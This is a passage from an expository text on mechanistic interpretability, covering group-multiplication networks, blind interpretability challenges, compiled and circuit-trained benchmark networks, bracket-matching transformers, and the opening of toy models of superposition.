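The networks discussed so far really were different. In a harder case, two teams gave different descriptions of the same kind of network trained on the same task. The task came from group theory. A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them into an element of the set, in which every element has an inverse that undoes it. Numbers under modular addition form a group, and so do the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, called permutations. Two permutations are combined by carrying out one after the other, and unlike in addition, the order matters. A network has to learn the result for each of the 120 × 120 = 14,400 ordered pairs. Researchers still use the task. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) trains networks on 40% of the pairs and tests them on the rest.

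Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks do this with matrices. A representation of a group assigns a matrix to each element, so that multiplying the matrices of two elements gives the matrix of their combination. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations. On this account, the embeddings store the matrices of *a* and *b*, and the ReLU layer multiplies them. The output layer then multiplies the result by the inverse of the matrix for each candidate answer *c* and adds up the diagonal entries. This sum is largest for the right answer, because the product is then the identity matrix. For rotations, the sum equals 2 cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), so the Clock is a special case of this algorithm.

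Their main network, trained on permutations of five objects, seemed to use two representations. One assigns +1 or −1 to a permutation, depending on whether it takes an even or odd number of swaps. The other, the standard representation, assigns it a 4 × 4 matrix. Together they accounted for nearly all of the embeddings and 84.8% of the variance in the logits. Discarding the part of the logits they did not account for lowered the loss by 70%. When Chughtai and colleagues removed the entries of the 4 × 4 product matrix from the neurons' activations, the loss rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing.

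The explanation was weakest for the multiplication step. The product matrix accounted for only 11% of the variance in the neurons that handled the 4 × 4 matrices. Most of the variance came from the two inputs separately, and 12% matched neither the inputs nor the product. Chughtai and colleagues showed that the product was present and that the answers depended on it, but they explained how ReLU computes it only for the representation by +1 and −1.

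Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the set-up and noticed that the inputs to almost every neuron took only a handful of distinct values. Each value corresponded to a set of permutations called a coset, such as all those that move an object from place 3 to place 1.

One of their neurons shows what the blocks are for. It helps to establish whether the two permutations together move an object from place 5 to place 1. This happens only if the first one carries the object to some place *j*, and the second one moves whatever is in place *j* to place 1. The neuron gets a number for each half of this journey:

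| Place in the middle | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| If the first permutation moves 5 to this place | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| If the second permutation moves this place to 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

The two numbers cancel if the places match, and otherwise their sum is positive or negative. ReLU turns a negative sum into zero, so the network needs another neuron with the signs reversed to detect those cases. When both neurons output zero, the object goes from 5 to 1. There are 25 combinations of starting and final places, and knowing which of them occur identifies the permutation, so no neuron has to multiply matrices.

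Stander and colleagues backed this account with causal experiments and concluded that Chughtai and colleagues had misread the same model. But much of the earlier evidence fits both accounts. Any quantity that depends only on where one object goes is a weighted sum of the entries of the 4 × 4 matrices, plus a constant. Embeddings made of coset values would therefore also lie almost entirely in the standard representation, so we can't tell from a high percentage of variance explained whether the network multiplies matrices or compares blocks.

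Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found a structure that both teams had overlooked. Each of the 4 × 4 matrices shuffles the same five evenly spaced vectors. A neuron's input from either permutation depends on where one of these vectors ends up, so it takes at most five values, which is the coset pattern. The values also come from the matrices, as Chughtai and colleagues had said.

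The network has neurons for each of the 25 ordered pairs of vectors. Their output weights penalise an answer according to how well it lines up one vector of the pair with the other. For the correct answer, the heaviest penalties would come from pairs in which both vectors are the same, but for those pairs the two inputs cancel and the neurons output zero. Without those penalties, the correct answer gets the highest logit. Wu and colleagues proved that this always happens for some representations.

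They then tested the account by using it to prove a minimum accuracy for each trained network. Their program ran three times faster than trying every question, and for 45% of their networks on five objects, it guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95%. Using only the two earlier explanations, they got no useful guarantee.

This is the best evidence in the dispute, because a proof has to allow for everything in the weights that the account leaves out. It supports the new account more strongly than it counts against the old ones, because the people who proposed the new account also wrote the proofs for all three. For the other 55% of the networks, the new account might be wrong, or the proof might allow for more error than there is. Wu and colleagues call their work a step towards unifying the two older explanations.

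### Whether all these networks share one algorithm

Olah and colleagues claimed that different networks develop similar features and circuits, an idea known as universality. If this is right, what researchers learn from one network will carry over to others. Chughtai and colleagues found only a weak form of universality. Their account fitted all the networks they studied, across seven mathematical groups and two architectures, but networks that differed only in the random seed learned different representations, and different numbers of them.

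McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) make a stronger claim in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*. They argue that Clock and Pizza networks carry out the same algorithm at a more abstract level, and they model it on the Chinese remainder theorem. Suppose a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder limits it to the coset 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second limits it to the coset 10, 23, 36 and so on. The number must be 10, the only one below 91 in both cosets.

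A prime such as 59 has no factors other than 1 and itself, so there are no such lists. McCracken and colleagues replace them with approximate cosets, sets of numbers that lie close together on the circle of a given frequency. A neuron that follows a wave is active on one such set. Each frequency narrows down the answer differently, and together they identify it.

This doesn't take many frequencies. According to a theorem in the paper, if a network adding modulo 59 used four random frequencies with equal weight, there would be at least a 50% chance that the right answer led every other by more than a tenth of its own score. For modulus 59,000, nine frequencies would be enough. In trained networks, the number of frequencies did grow roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. McCracken and colleagues also replaced neurons with fitted waves in networks of one to four layers, and in most settings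 the accuracy stayed at 100%. When they trained networks to add modulo 66, which is not prime, the networks favoured frequencies that give exact cosets.

McCracken and colleagues also found that networks with one hidden layer and no embedding table learn about *n*/2 frequencies for a modulus *n*, while networks with an embedding table or another layer learn only a handful. They don't know what causes this difference, but it may be why the two-layer network of He and colleagues used every frequency while the transformer of Nanda and colleagues used five.

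The experiments are good evidence that waves, and the use of several frequencies to narrow down the answer, recur across architectures. They may recur even in some of the networks that Zhong and colleagues couldn't classify, since plotting waves of different frequencies against each other can produce curves like the ones they saw. The extension to other groups is still a conjecture, because McCracken and colleagues tested only modular addition. For permutations, they relied on the coset account by Stander and colleagues, which Wu and colleagues considered incomplete.

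The claim is also broad because it leaves out so much detail. Almost any network whose neurons follow waves of several frequencies would fit it, whether the network multiplies or averages. Knowing the shared template helps a researcher decide what to look for in a new network, but not predict what the network will do when something goes wrong. When Zhong and colleagues left their networks with a single circle, the Pizza network's accuracy fell to zero for certain differences between *a* and *b*, while the Clock network's accuracy didn't depend on the difference.

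## Blind tests: recovering a rule that only the setter knows

Knowing what a good algorithm for a task would look like helps researchers search a network's weights, but it may also lead them to see that algorithm when the network doesn't use it, as the dispute over permutation networks shows. A blind test guards against this. One person invents a rule, trains a network on it, and gives the solvers only the network.

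Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, set two such challenges in February 2023. In each, solvers had to recover the rule and show how the network applied it. Casper had complained that the field practised "streetlight interpretability", choosing models and tasks because they were easy to explain. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved both challenges that May, the second with a reservation.

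### An image classifier with a secret template

The first network sorted images from MNIST, a standard set of 28-by-28-pixel handwritten digits, into two classes. Casper's rule assigned each image a class based on its distance from a template, an image of a 1 that he had chosen. The distance was the sum of the differences in brightness at each pixel. Images very close to the template or very far from it belonged to class 1, and those in between belonged to class 0. The network got 95.58% of the test images right.

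Heimersheim and Hobbhahn (2023), in *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges*, started with a layer of 200 neurons near the output. They plotted each image's activations along the two directions of greatest variation, and the points formed a V, with class 0 at the corner and class 1 along the arms. For each neuron, they then generated an image that activated it strongly. This image resembled a 1 for 48 neurons, the detectors, and the negative of a 1 for 31 others, the anti-detectors. The remaining 121 neurons did nothing useful. The network answers class 1 if either group is active enough, and class 0 otherwise.

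Casper had included the template among his hints. On the plot it lay at the very end of one arm, and its negative matched the direction of the other. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn arrived at a formula that multiplies each pixel of an image by the template's pixel minus one half, adds up the products, and assigns class 0 if the total falls within a middle band. This looks unlike Casper's distance but is nearly equivalent to it. If *x* is a pixel's brightness, between 0 and 1, and the template's pixel *t* is either 0 or 1, then

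Σ|*x* − *t*| = Σ*t* − 2 Σ*x*(*t* − ½).

The distance therefore falls steadily as the total rises, so a middle band of distances corresponds to a middle band of totals. The match isn't exact, because some of the template's pixels are grey. The formula gave the same answer as the network for 96.2% of the images.

To check the mechanism, the solvers first set groups of neurons to zero. This failed because the anti-detectors are normally below zero when they detect nothing, so zeroing them pushed almost every image into class 1. They then used each neuron's lowest value in the dataset instead. Disabling the anti-detectors this way reduced accuracy to chance on images resembling the negative and hardly changed it on those resembling the template. Disabling the detectors had the opposite effect. Finally, they used causal scrubbing, replacing each neuron's activation with its activation on another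 image that their account treats as equivalent for that neuron. Between 93% and 94% of the network's labels stayed the same, so the account doesn't explain about 6% of the network's behaviour.

In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Casper confirmed the rule and called the solution a clear win for the field. But the test wasn't entirely blind. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn had inferred from the neurons that the rule involved some kind of 1, but they got the exact template from Casper's hint. Another participant used the hint to find the rule by trying out the network, without any mechanistic work. Casper regretted giving the hint, although he was confident that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn would have succeeded without it.

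### A transformer that did not learn the rule

The second network was a one-layer transformer much like the one that adds modulo 113. It takes two numbers *x* and *y*, each from 0 to 112, and answers 0 or 1. Casper trained it on half of the possible pairs, and it labels 98.6% of all pairs correctly. His rule computes a score *z*, starting at 0, in four steps:

1. If *x*² < 200√*y*, add 3.
2. If *y*² < 600√*x*, subtract 2.
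3. Round *x*^1.5 down to a whole number, take the remainder after division by 8, subtract 5, and add the result.
4. If *x* + *y* < 133 and *z* is now below −3, add 5.5.

The label is 0 if *z* is negative and 1 otherwise. The third step makes the labels change abruptly between neighbouring values of *x*. For *x* = 35, the remainder is 7 and the label is 1 for every *y*. For *x* = 36, the remainder is 0, and the label is 0 up to *y* = 41, 1 from 42 to 59, and 0 again from 60 onward.

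Heimersheim and Hobbhahn describe their solution in a second post with the same title. They fixed each attention head at its average behaviour, and the network still gave its original answer for 92.9% of the pairs. With attention fixed, the residual stream is just a sum of one vector for *x* and one for *y*. Only two directions in it mattered much, so two sums largely determine the answer:

α = *a*₁(*x*) + *a*₂(*y*) and β = *b*₁(*x*) + *b*₂(*y*).

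The network answers 1 if both α and β pass their thresholds, and the MLP layer mostly just combines these two conditions. Each of the four functions is a list with a separate entry for every number, and the solvers found no square roots or remainders in them. They concluded that the network had memorised the shapes of the two regions in compressed form and filled in the missing pairs from nearby ones. If they are right, the network never learned Casper's rule, so nobody could recover it from the weights.

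The two sums reproduce 97.9% of the fixed-attention network's answers, but only 91.5% of the original network's. Causal scrubbing of the original network left about 94% of its answers unchanged. (The post gives this test a maximum of 98.6% but reports 99.3% for one variant, so small differences between its figures mean little.) The scrubbing started from the activations after attention, so it tested how the network gets from α and β to an answer, not how it computes α and β. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn expected the attention layer to contain only noise that the rest of the network had learned to work around. As this predicts, the pairs whose answers changed when they fixed attention lay close to the thresholds, but they didn't regard that as proof.

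*Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)* explains the same weights differently. When its author holds all but two of the attention heads constant, the network's agreement with its original answers rises from 92.9% to 98.9%. The two free heads seem to carry information about *y*, so attention isn't just noise. On this account, the network treats each value of *x* as a row of labels with one of six patterns, such as all 1, or 0 followed by 1. Neurons build these patterns by pushing the left part, the right part or the whole of a row towards one label. Four of the 1,024 neurons, chosen for the purpose, reproduce the network's answers on 98.7% of the pairs when the others are set to zero.

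That is a better match than the two sums achieve, but the author already knew Casper's rule and drew its boundaries on the plots, so this analysis wasn't blind. The author also set a transformer's weights by hand to carry out the rule in a similar way. This shows only that the method can work, and the author doesn't claim to be certain. The two accounts may be compatible, since a network could store a pattern for each row and still interpolate the points where the labels change. No accepted test decides between them. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) still lists the lack of a precise notion of a valid interpretation among the field's main difficulties.

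### What the setter and the solvers concluded

Casper accepted the second solution "with an asterisk", even though it didn't contain the rule, because he thought there was little room to improve on it. He was still puzzled that the network learned the erratic stripes very well but made mistakes only near the curved boundaries. The stored lists may partly explain this. The stripes come from the third step, which depends on *x* alone, so a separate entry for each *x* can record them, whereas a curved boundary depends on *x* and *y* together. According to the rival account, attention also passes on *y* only imprecisely, which would blur the points where a row changes label.

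Casper argued more broadly that hand-picked tasks encourage the belief that networks work out a compact program from their examples. If networks mostly interpolate instead, researchers shouldn't expect to find something like the trigonometric method for modular addition in an ordinary network. Understanding a network also wouldn't necessarily teach them anything about its subject, which would weaken the case for "microscope AI", the idea of learning about the world by studying what a trained network has learned.

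Casper drew this lesson after reading the post by the solvers, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn, who didn't see the missing rule as a loss for mechanistic interpretability. They had wanted to know what the network does and had found out most of it, and they doubted that the rule would help anyone predict the network's behaviour. Casper agreed that in general the missing rule wasn't a loss.

They are right that explaining a network and recovering its training rule are different goals, and that the second can be impossible. Their last claim is harder to accept. Casper's rule agrees with the network on 98.6% of the pairs and the two sums on 91.5%, so someone who only wanted to predict the network's answers would do better with the rule. But the rule can't predict which pairs the network gets wrong, or what happens when someone changes its activations. One network trained on half the pairs of a deliberately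 awkward rule is thin evidence for Casper's pessimism about networks in general, though it does show that a simple training rule need not leave a simple program in the weights.

### Networks with a known mechanism

A solver who recovers the secret rule may still be wrong about how the network applies it. To be able to check the solver's explanation of the mechanism too, researchers build a known mechanism into the network.

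*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that translates programs into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. An operation applied to each position separately becomes an MLP layer, and one that selects positions and averages their values becomes an attention head. One program computes what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. In the compiled network, an MLP layer writes 1 at every x and 0 elsewhere, and an attention head averages these numbers over the tokens so far. For the input "xacx", the results are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. Every variable has its own dimensions in the residual stream, so a researcher can check exactly whether an interpretability method finds it.

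One objection is that training doesn't produce networks like the compiled ones, where most weights and activations are zero and no two features share a dimension. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) warns that findings on compiled networks may not carry over to trained ones.

Lindner and colleagues tried to make their networks more realistic by compressing the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The letter-counting network worked as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. A compressed network that sorts numbers also stayed almost perfectly accurate, but its layers' outputs had a similarity of only about 0.8 to the originals, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. It seemed to have stored each number's target position as a single quantity, whereas the program used a separate dimension for every possible position. The program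 was therefore no longer an exact answer key for the network. Lindner and colleagues advise treating success on compiled networks as a minimum requirement for a method, not as full validation.

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) answer the objection in *InterpBench*. They train networks by the usual gradual adjustment, but add penalties that force them to follow a chosen circuit. Suppose the circuit for adding three numbers first computes *a* + *b* and then adds *c*. The first sum is 3 for the inputs 1, 2, 3 and 9 for the inputs 4, 5, 6. If we run the circuit on 1, 2, 3 but replace the first sum with 9, it outputs 9 + 3 = 12. Training makes the same swap in the part of the network that is supposed to hold the first sum, and penalises any output other than 12.

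This isn't enough, because parts outside the circuit can still affect the output. Gupta and colleagues therefore also swapped activations in those parts and penalised any change in the output. They trained 86 small transformers this way, 85 of them on circuits from compiled programs. The weights they plotted were distributed much like those of an ordinarily trained network. They also ran a circuit-finding method called ACDC on circuit-trained, ordinary and compiled networks, and removed the parts it rejected. The accuracy of the circuit-trained networks then followed that of the ordinary ones more closely than the compiled networks' accuracy did.

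On this benchmark, ACDC, which intervenes on connections to see whether they matter, clearly beat subnetwork probing. The two had looked about equally good in earlier tests on a few tasks.

Still, these networks only partly answer the objection. Their gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes, were unusually small, possibly because Gupta and colleagues trained the networks until they followed the circuit perfectly. This may have put gradient-based methods at a disadvantage. The circuits also may not be completely accurate, because setting parts outside them to zero changed the output, although that test is unreliable. And each network performs only one task, with too few features to show superposition.

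Anders and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Crafting polysemantic transformer benchmarks with known circuits*, worked on this last limitation by training several known circuits into one network with a shared MLP layer. They hoped that polysemantic neurons would form there but didn't get to test whether any had. They also tightened the penalty by disturbing a random selection of spare parts together, because two spare parts can compensate for each other if training disturbs only one at a time.

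Researchers can tune their methods to familiar tasks even when the mechanism is known. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, therefore includes two extensively studied tasks and two chosen because nobody had studied them.

### Puzzles for human solvers

Other setters have continued to make challenges for people. Alejandro Acelas designed three in which solvers submit either a labelling function or a set of weights, and a program scores the submission on held-out data. This gives a clear measure of success, but it doesn't assess the solver's explanation.

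The trading firm Jane Street published a network that outputs 0 for almost every input and left solvers to discover what it was for. One solver saw at once from the whole-number weights that somebody had designed it by hand. He worked out that its last layers compare 16 numbers with 16 stored ones, using

ReLU(*v* − *s* − 1) − 2 ReLU(*v* − *s*) + ReLU(*v* − *s* + 1),

which is 1 if the whole numbers *v* and *s* are equal and 0 otherwise. Such a tidy device is a help that solvers can't expect from a trained network.

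In 2026, David Bau's laboratory began releasing *Mech Interp Puzzles*, a monthly series that asks solvers to work out the algorithm a small trained network has learned. In one puzzle, the network counts the different symbols in a sequence of 10 tokens, drawn from 10 possible symbols. In another, it finds the largest number in a list. That puzzle has two versions, a one-layer transformer for single digits and a two-layer transformer that reads two-digit numbers one digit at a time. The laboratory paused the series for the summer and planned to resume in September.

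Unlike in Casper's arrangement, the solvers of these puzzles know the task from the start and have to find only the method. The networks learned that method in training, so there is no program to check a proposed solution against, as there would be with a compiled network. The solution has to pass ablation tests and the other tests of an explanation.

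## Matching brackets: why inspecting one part at a time can mislead

In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to match brackets. They found that the networks' attention mostly did not look like the textbook method for the task, which researchers might expect a trained network to use. They argue that myopic methods, which examine one component at a time, such as a single attention pattern or weight matrix, can't establish what a network does.

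### The stack, and where attention ought to point

A Dyck language consists of all correctly nested strings of brackets of one or more types. With round and curly brackets, `{()}` is correct and `({)}` is not, because the bracket that opened last must close first. Researchers often limit the depth, which is the number of brackets open at the same time.

The textbook method uses a stack, a list that changes only at its end. An opening bracket goes onto the end of the list. A closing bracket must match the last item, which it removes. For the string `({}{()})`, the stack changes like this:

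| Bracket read | `(` | `{` | `}` | `{` | `(` | `)` | `}` | `)` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack afterwards | `(` | `({` | `(` | `({` | `({(` | `({` | `(` | empty |

After the sixth bracket, the only closing bracket allowed is `}`, whose partner is two places back. After the seventh, it is `)`, whose partner is six places back. A network that predicts the next bracket therefore needs the type of the last unclosed bracket, however far back that is.

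A transformer has no stack, but it can use attention to retrieve information from any earlier position. The obvious solution is for one head to put all its attention on the last unclosed bracket and copy that bracket's type. Ebrahimi and colleagues reported such stack-like attention in 2020, and Yao and colleagues supported the idea with a mathematical construction in 2021.

### Accurate networks with other attention patterns

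Wen and colleagues trained transformers with two layers and one attention head per layer. The training strings had two types of bracket, a depth of at most four and fewer than 28 brackets. Every network predicted at least 97% of closing brackets correctly on new strings of this kind. Yet the attention in the second layer usually wasn't stack-like, and it differed between networks that started from different random weights.

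Wen and colleagues measured the differences by running pairs of networks on the same string and adding up the squared differences between their attention proportions. Across 40 starting points, the average was 2.20 for networks with information about position and 2.27 for those without, compared with 2.85 for patterns generated at random. But trained networks can differ more than random patterns do. In a slightly different architecture, the trained networks' second layers differed by 7.7 and random patterns by only 3.33, probably because two patterns focused on different places differ more than two diffuse ones.

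The variation shrank to 0.24 when the researchers fixed the first layer so that it supplied only each bracket's type and depth. But the patterns still changed with the learning rate and with how the first layer encoded type and depth, and most were still not stack-like.

### Matched pairs have to cancel

Wen and colleagues then worked out what all perfect solutions with such a first layer have in common. In the second layer, each earlier bracket adds a vector to the prediction, weighted by the attention it receives. A closed pair of brackets doesn't affect what may come next, so the weighted vectors from its two brackets should cancel.

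Let *a* and *b* be the first layer's vectors for an opening bracket and its partner, and *c* the vector for the closing bracket the network has just read. The matrix *M* determines the attention scores, and *V* determines what each bracket contributes. Cancellation means that

exp(*a* · *Mc*) *Va* + exp(*b* · *Mc*) *Vb* = 0.

The exponentials are the amounts of attention before the network scales them to add up to one. Since *Va* and *Vb* don't depend on *c*, the two exponentials must stay in the same ratio for every *c*. This gives the perfect-balance condition:

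(*a* − *b*) · *M*(*c* − *c*′) = 0

for every matched pair and any two closing brackets *c* and *c*′. In words, one partner may get a higher attention score than the other, but the difference between their scores must be the same whichever closing bracket the network has just read.

The proof that a perfect network must satisfy this condition works by adding more and more matched pairs to a string, much like the pumping lemma in formal language theory. Suppose the unclosed brackets contribute (1, 0) if the last of them is round and (0, 1) if it is curly, and each matched pair leaves a remainder of (0.1, 0.1). After 1,000 pairs, the totals are (101, 100) and (100, 101). The network rescales them to length one, which gives (0.711, 0.704) and (0.704, 0.711), and these are hard to tell apart. With enough pairs the difference becomes too small to use, so matched pairs can't leave any remainder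 in a network that is right at every length.

Many attention patterns satisfy the condition. The simplest has *M* = 0, so that every earlier position gets equal attention. Wen and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer can solve the task this way. Its first layer computes the depth by comparing the numbers of opening and closing brackets. In the second layer, each opening bracket adds a vector for its type and depth, and the matching closing bracket subtracts it. After the first six brackets of `({}{()})`, the sum contains only "round at depth 1" and "curly at depth 2". The MLP layer picks the deeper one and predicts `}`. The sum holds everything that was on the stack, even though the attention pattern is uniform. Networks that Wen and colleagues trained with attention fixed in this way reached more than 99% accuracy.

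A transformer can also use methods other than pointing and summing. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) describes a hand-built transformer, based on work by Yang and colleagues, that checks strings with one type of bracket nested at most two deep. It marks every adjacent matching pair, then ignores those brackets and marks the pairs that have become adjacent. In `(())(()())`, the first round leaves `()()`, and the second leaves nothing.

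The proof that balance is enough for a perfect solution assumes a nonstandard network. Its MLP has six layers instead of the usual two, and it rescales the output of attention before adding it to the residual stream. With the standard order of these steps, matched pairs that cancel still take up attention, so in a long string the useful part of the output shrinks towards zero. A similar balance condition is still necessary in that case, but it no longer guarantees a solution.

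### Balance at limited length

Networks train on strings of limited length, so they can afford small remainders. For strings of length *N*, Wen and colleagues proved an approximate version of the condition:

‖*S*‖ ≤ (*C*/*N*) *P*.

Here *S* is the remainder that one matched pair leaves, *P* is the size of the total contribution from a short reference string, and *C* doesn't depend on *N*. A string of length *N* contains at most *N*/2 matched pairs, so remainders this small add up to at most a fixed multiple of *P*.

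The theorem applies only to networks that are very nearly perfect. With the bracket types, depth and probabilities used in the experiments, it covers strings of length 33 or more, and even at length 33 the loss would have to be below about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁰. The trained networks had 97% accuracy on shorter strings, so they are far from meeting this condition. The theorem gives a reason to expect that balance helps, but it doesn't prove that these networks were balanced.

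### A property that no single part has

Suppose an opening bracket always gets three times as much attention as its closing partner. The pair still cancels if the vector that *V* produces for the closing bracket, before the network multiplies it by attention, is three times as large as the opening bracket's and points the opposite way. One has to multiply the attention by these vectors to see that the pair cancels. The attention alone shows an unexplained preference for opening brackets, and *V* alone shows unexplained large vectors for closing ones.

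This is a simple case of non-modular computation, in which the work is spread over several parts so that no part's job can be described on its own. (The term has nothing to do with modular addition.) Whether a computation counts as non-modular depends on how we divide up the network. If we treat the attention and *V* as one part, its job is easy to describe, because it adds up the unclosed brackets. Finding a better division is harder when many neurons share the work, as with the dense neurons of a network that finds the second-largest number in a list.

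Wen and colleagues make a similar point about weight matrices, using pruning, which sets some weights to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. They proved that a large transformer with random weights very probably contains a close approximation of any given smaller one, which pruning can uncover. The large network needs four times as many layers. Half of them do the smaller network's computation, and the rest only pass information along. These pass-through layers can be anywhere in the network. So for any matrix in the large network, there are two ways of pruning that give that matrix the same entries but make the whole network compute different functions, and inspecting that matrix alone can't distinguish them.

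This proof shows only that such networks exist, not that training produces them, and comparing all their matrices would reveal how they differ. But trained networks can also mislead people who look at one attention head. Wen and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer to repeat each bracket it received, which it did with over 96% accuracy. Some of its heads attended neatly to closing brackets or to one bracket type. Repeating a bracket requires neither pattern, because the residual stream already contains the current bracket.

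Testing heads one at a time has a similar weakness. Wen and colleagues compare two 2019 studies of language models. Kovaleva and colleagues disabled single heads and found that the most important ones were usually not the readable ones. Voita and colleagues removed many heads while the rest of the network adapted, and most of the remaining heads had recognisable functions. Wen and colleagues suspect that the results differ because the studies define importance differently. Heads may do a job as a group, in which case disabling one mainly shows how the others perform without a chance to adjust.

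### Training a network towards balance

The balance condition also suggested a way to improve the networks, which did much worse on long strings than on short ones. Wen and colleagues put between one and four nested pairs of brackets in front of a training string and penalised the network for any change this caused in its outputs, since complete pairs shouldn't affect later predictions. They then tested the network on strings of 400 to 500 brackets, about 16 times the training length.

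The penalty reduced the remainders from matched pairs and improved accuracy on the long strings. Among networks trained without it, those with larger remainders tended to do worse. This correlation disappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment on strings that could end with brackets still open, although the penalty still helped considerably. A network's balance therefore does not reliably predict how well it will handle longer inputs. The penalty also acts directly on the network's outputs, so it might help by teaching the network to ignore completed pairs by any means, not specifically through balanced attention.

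### How far the argument reaches

Wen and colleagues say their results don't contradict work that reverse-engineers a particular network's whole circuit, such as Nanda and colleagues' analysis of modular addition. They also allow that readable attention can emerge, and it does on a harder version of the task. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer, one-head transformers on strings with 20 to 40 bracket types and a maximum depth of 10, 14 or 18. The second layer put about 98% of its attention on the last unclosed bracket, as the textbook method suggests.

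The results may differ because of the number of combinations of type and depth, though neither paper tests this. The summing method uses a separate direction for each combination. Two types and four depths need only 8 directions, but 20 types and 10 depths need 200, and these networks had at most 64 dimensions. Pointing at one bracket doesn't require a separate direction for each combination.

To test whether the network relied on this attention pattern, Sharma and colleagues blocked the connection to the last unclosed bracket and measured accuracy on pairs at least ten places apart. On the harder versions, accuracy fell by 97 percentage points on average, compared with 1.4 points when they blocked a random connection. They also fitted linear formulas that partly recovered depth and distance from the residual stream. Removing a few of the directions these formulas used had almost no effect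 on accuracy, so a network may not need the information that a researcher can read from it at that point. But when they removed such directions from the vectors that determine the attention scores, attention to the correct bracket fell by 78 to 89 percentage points, so the result depended on where in the computation they intervened. In one further training run, the first layer, rather than the second, attended to the correct bracket, so checking only the second layer would have missed it.

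Researchers claim that some newer methods follow the whole computation. Wu and colleagues' proofs for permutation networks bound the effect of everything in the weights. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) translate a trained transformer into a program in a variant of RASP, the language that Lindner and colleagues compiled into networks. The first translation covers every path through the network and is exact if linear operations can replace the steps that rescale activations. For a four-layer network that finds the most frequent letter in a string, this translation had more than 16 million lines. They then removed whatever the network's answers didn't depend on, which left three lines.

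They also translated a network trained on one type of bracket, nested at most four deep, into a program. The program attends equally to all positions, which gives it the proportions of opening and closing brackets. It allows another opening bracket if fewer than four are unclosed, a closing bracket if there are more opening than closing brackets so far, and the end of the string if the numbers are equal. The attention pattern alone would not have revealed these rules. With only one bracket type, the network never has to remember which type is open, so this example leaves out the part of the task that needs a stack. A circuit for nesting depth has also been found in a language model trained with nearly all its weights at zero.

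Huang and colleagues count a translation as successful if it matches all of the network's predictions on at least 90% of inputs. They succeeded for 9 of the 14 formal languages on which their networks could handle strings longer than those in training, and for none of the three on which the networks couldn't. They think networks that fail on longer strings probably don't contain a short program to find. But the method can also fail for technical reasons. For brackets nested at most three deep, it failed because linear operations could not replace the rescaling steps. The ordinary networks that Wen and colleagues trained did poorly on longer strings, so this method may not work on them either.

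## Storing more features than there are dimensions

A space can have only as many directions at right angles to one another as it has dimensions. This limit may have kept the harder bracket networks from using the summing method. Superposition avoids the limit by letting directions overlap. Researchers had suspected for some years that superposition causes polysemantic neurons, but they couldn't check because nobody has a full list of the features in a network trained on images or text. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) solved this problem by inventing the features. They trained small networks to store these features and found superposition in the weights.

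### Compressing a list of features and restoring it

The input *x* is a list of *n* numbers, one for each feature. With probability *S*, the sparsity, a feature is absent and its number is 0. Otherwise the number is random, between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into a hidden vector *h* of only *m* numbers and restores the list from it:

*h* = *Wx*

*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*) = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*)

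Column *i* of the matrix *W* is the direction *W*ᵢ that represents feature *i*, so *h* is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by its feature's value. To read feature *i* back, the network takes the dot product of *h* with *W*ᵢ, adds a bias and applies ReLU. This works perfectly if all the directions are one unit long and at right angles to each other. If *W*ᵢ · *W*ⱼ isn't zero, an active feature *j* also changes the reading for feature *i*, which is called interference.

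Training minimises the loss

*L* = Σₓ Σᵢ *I*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ)²,

where the importance *I*ᵢ sets the cost of an error on feature *i*. Importance stands in for how useful a feature would be in a real task, as floppy ears are for telling dog breeds apart. Sparsity imitates the rarity of most real features. In text, as Elhage and colleagues point out, few words refer to Martin Luther King.

### Five features in two dimensions

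When features are rare enough, a network with five features and two dimensions arranges their directions as a pentagon, 72 degrees apart. If each direction is one unit long, neighbouring directions have a dot product of cos 72° = 0.31, and the other pairs have a dot product of cos 144° = −0.81. If only feature 1 is active, with value 1, the five readings before the bias and ReLU are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31, though all but the first should be zero. ReLU removes the two negative readings, and a bias of −0.31 removes the two readings of 0.31.

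The bias also lowers the correct reading from 1 to 0.69. Longer directions can correct this, but not for every value of the feature. With directions of length 1.20 and a bias of −0.45, a value of 1 comes back as 1, but 0.5 comes back as 0.28, and anything below 0.31 comes back as 0. The trained networks had only a slight negative bias and somewhat lengthened directions. This compromise leaves some of the interference.

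More serious errors occur when two features are active together. With both at value 1 and directions of length one, the results depend on which two they are:

| Active features | Readings before bias and ReLU | Output with a bias of −0.31 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31 | 0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
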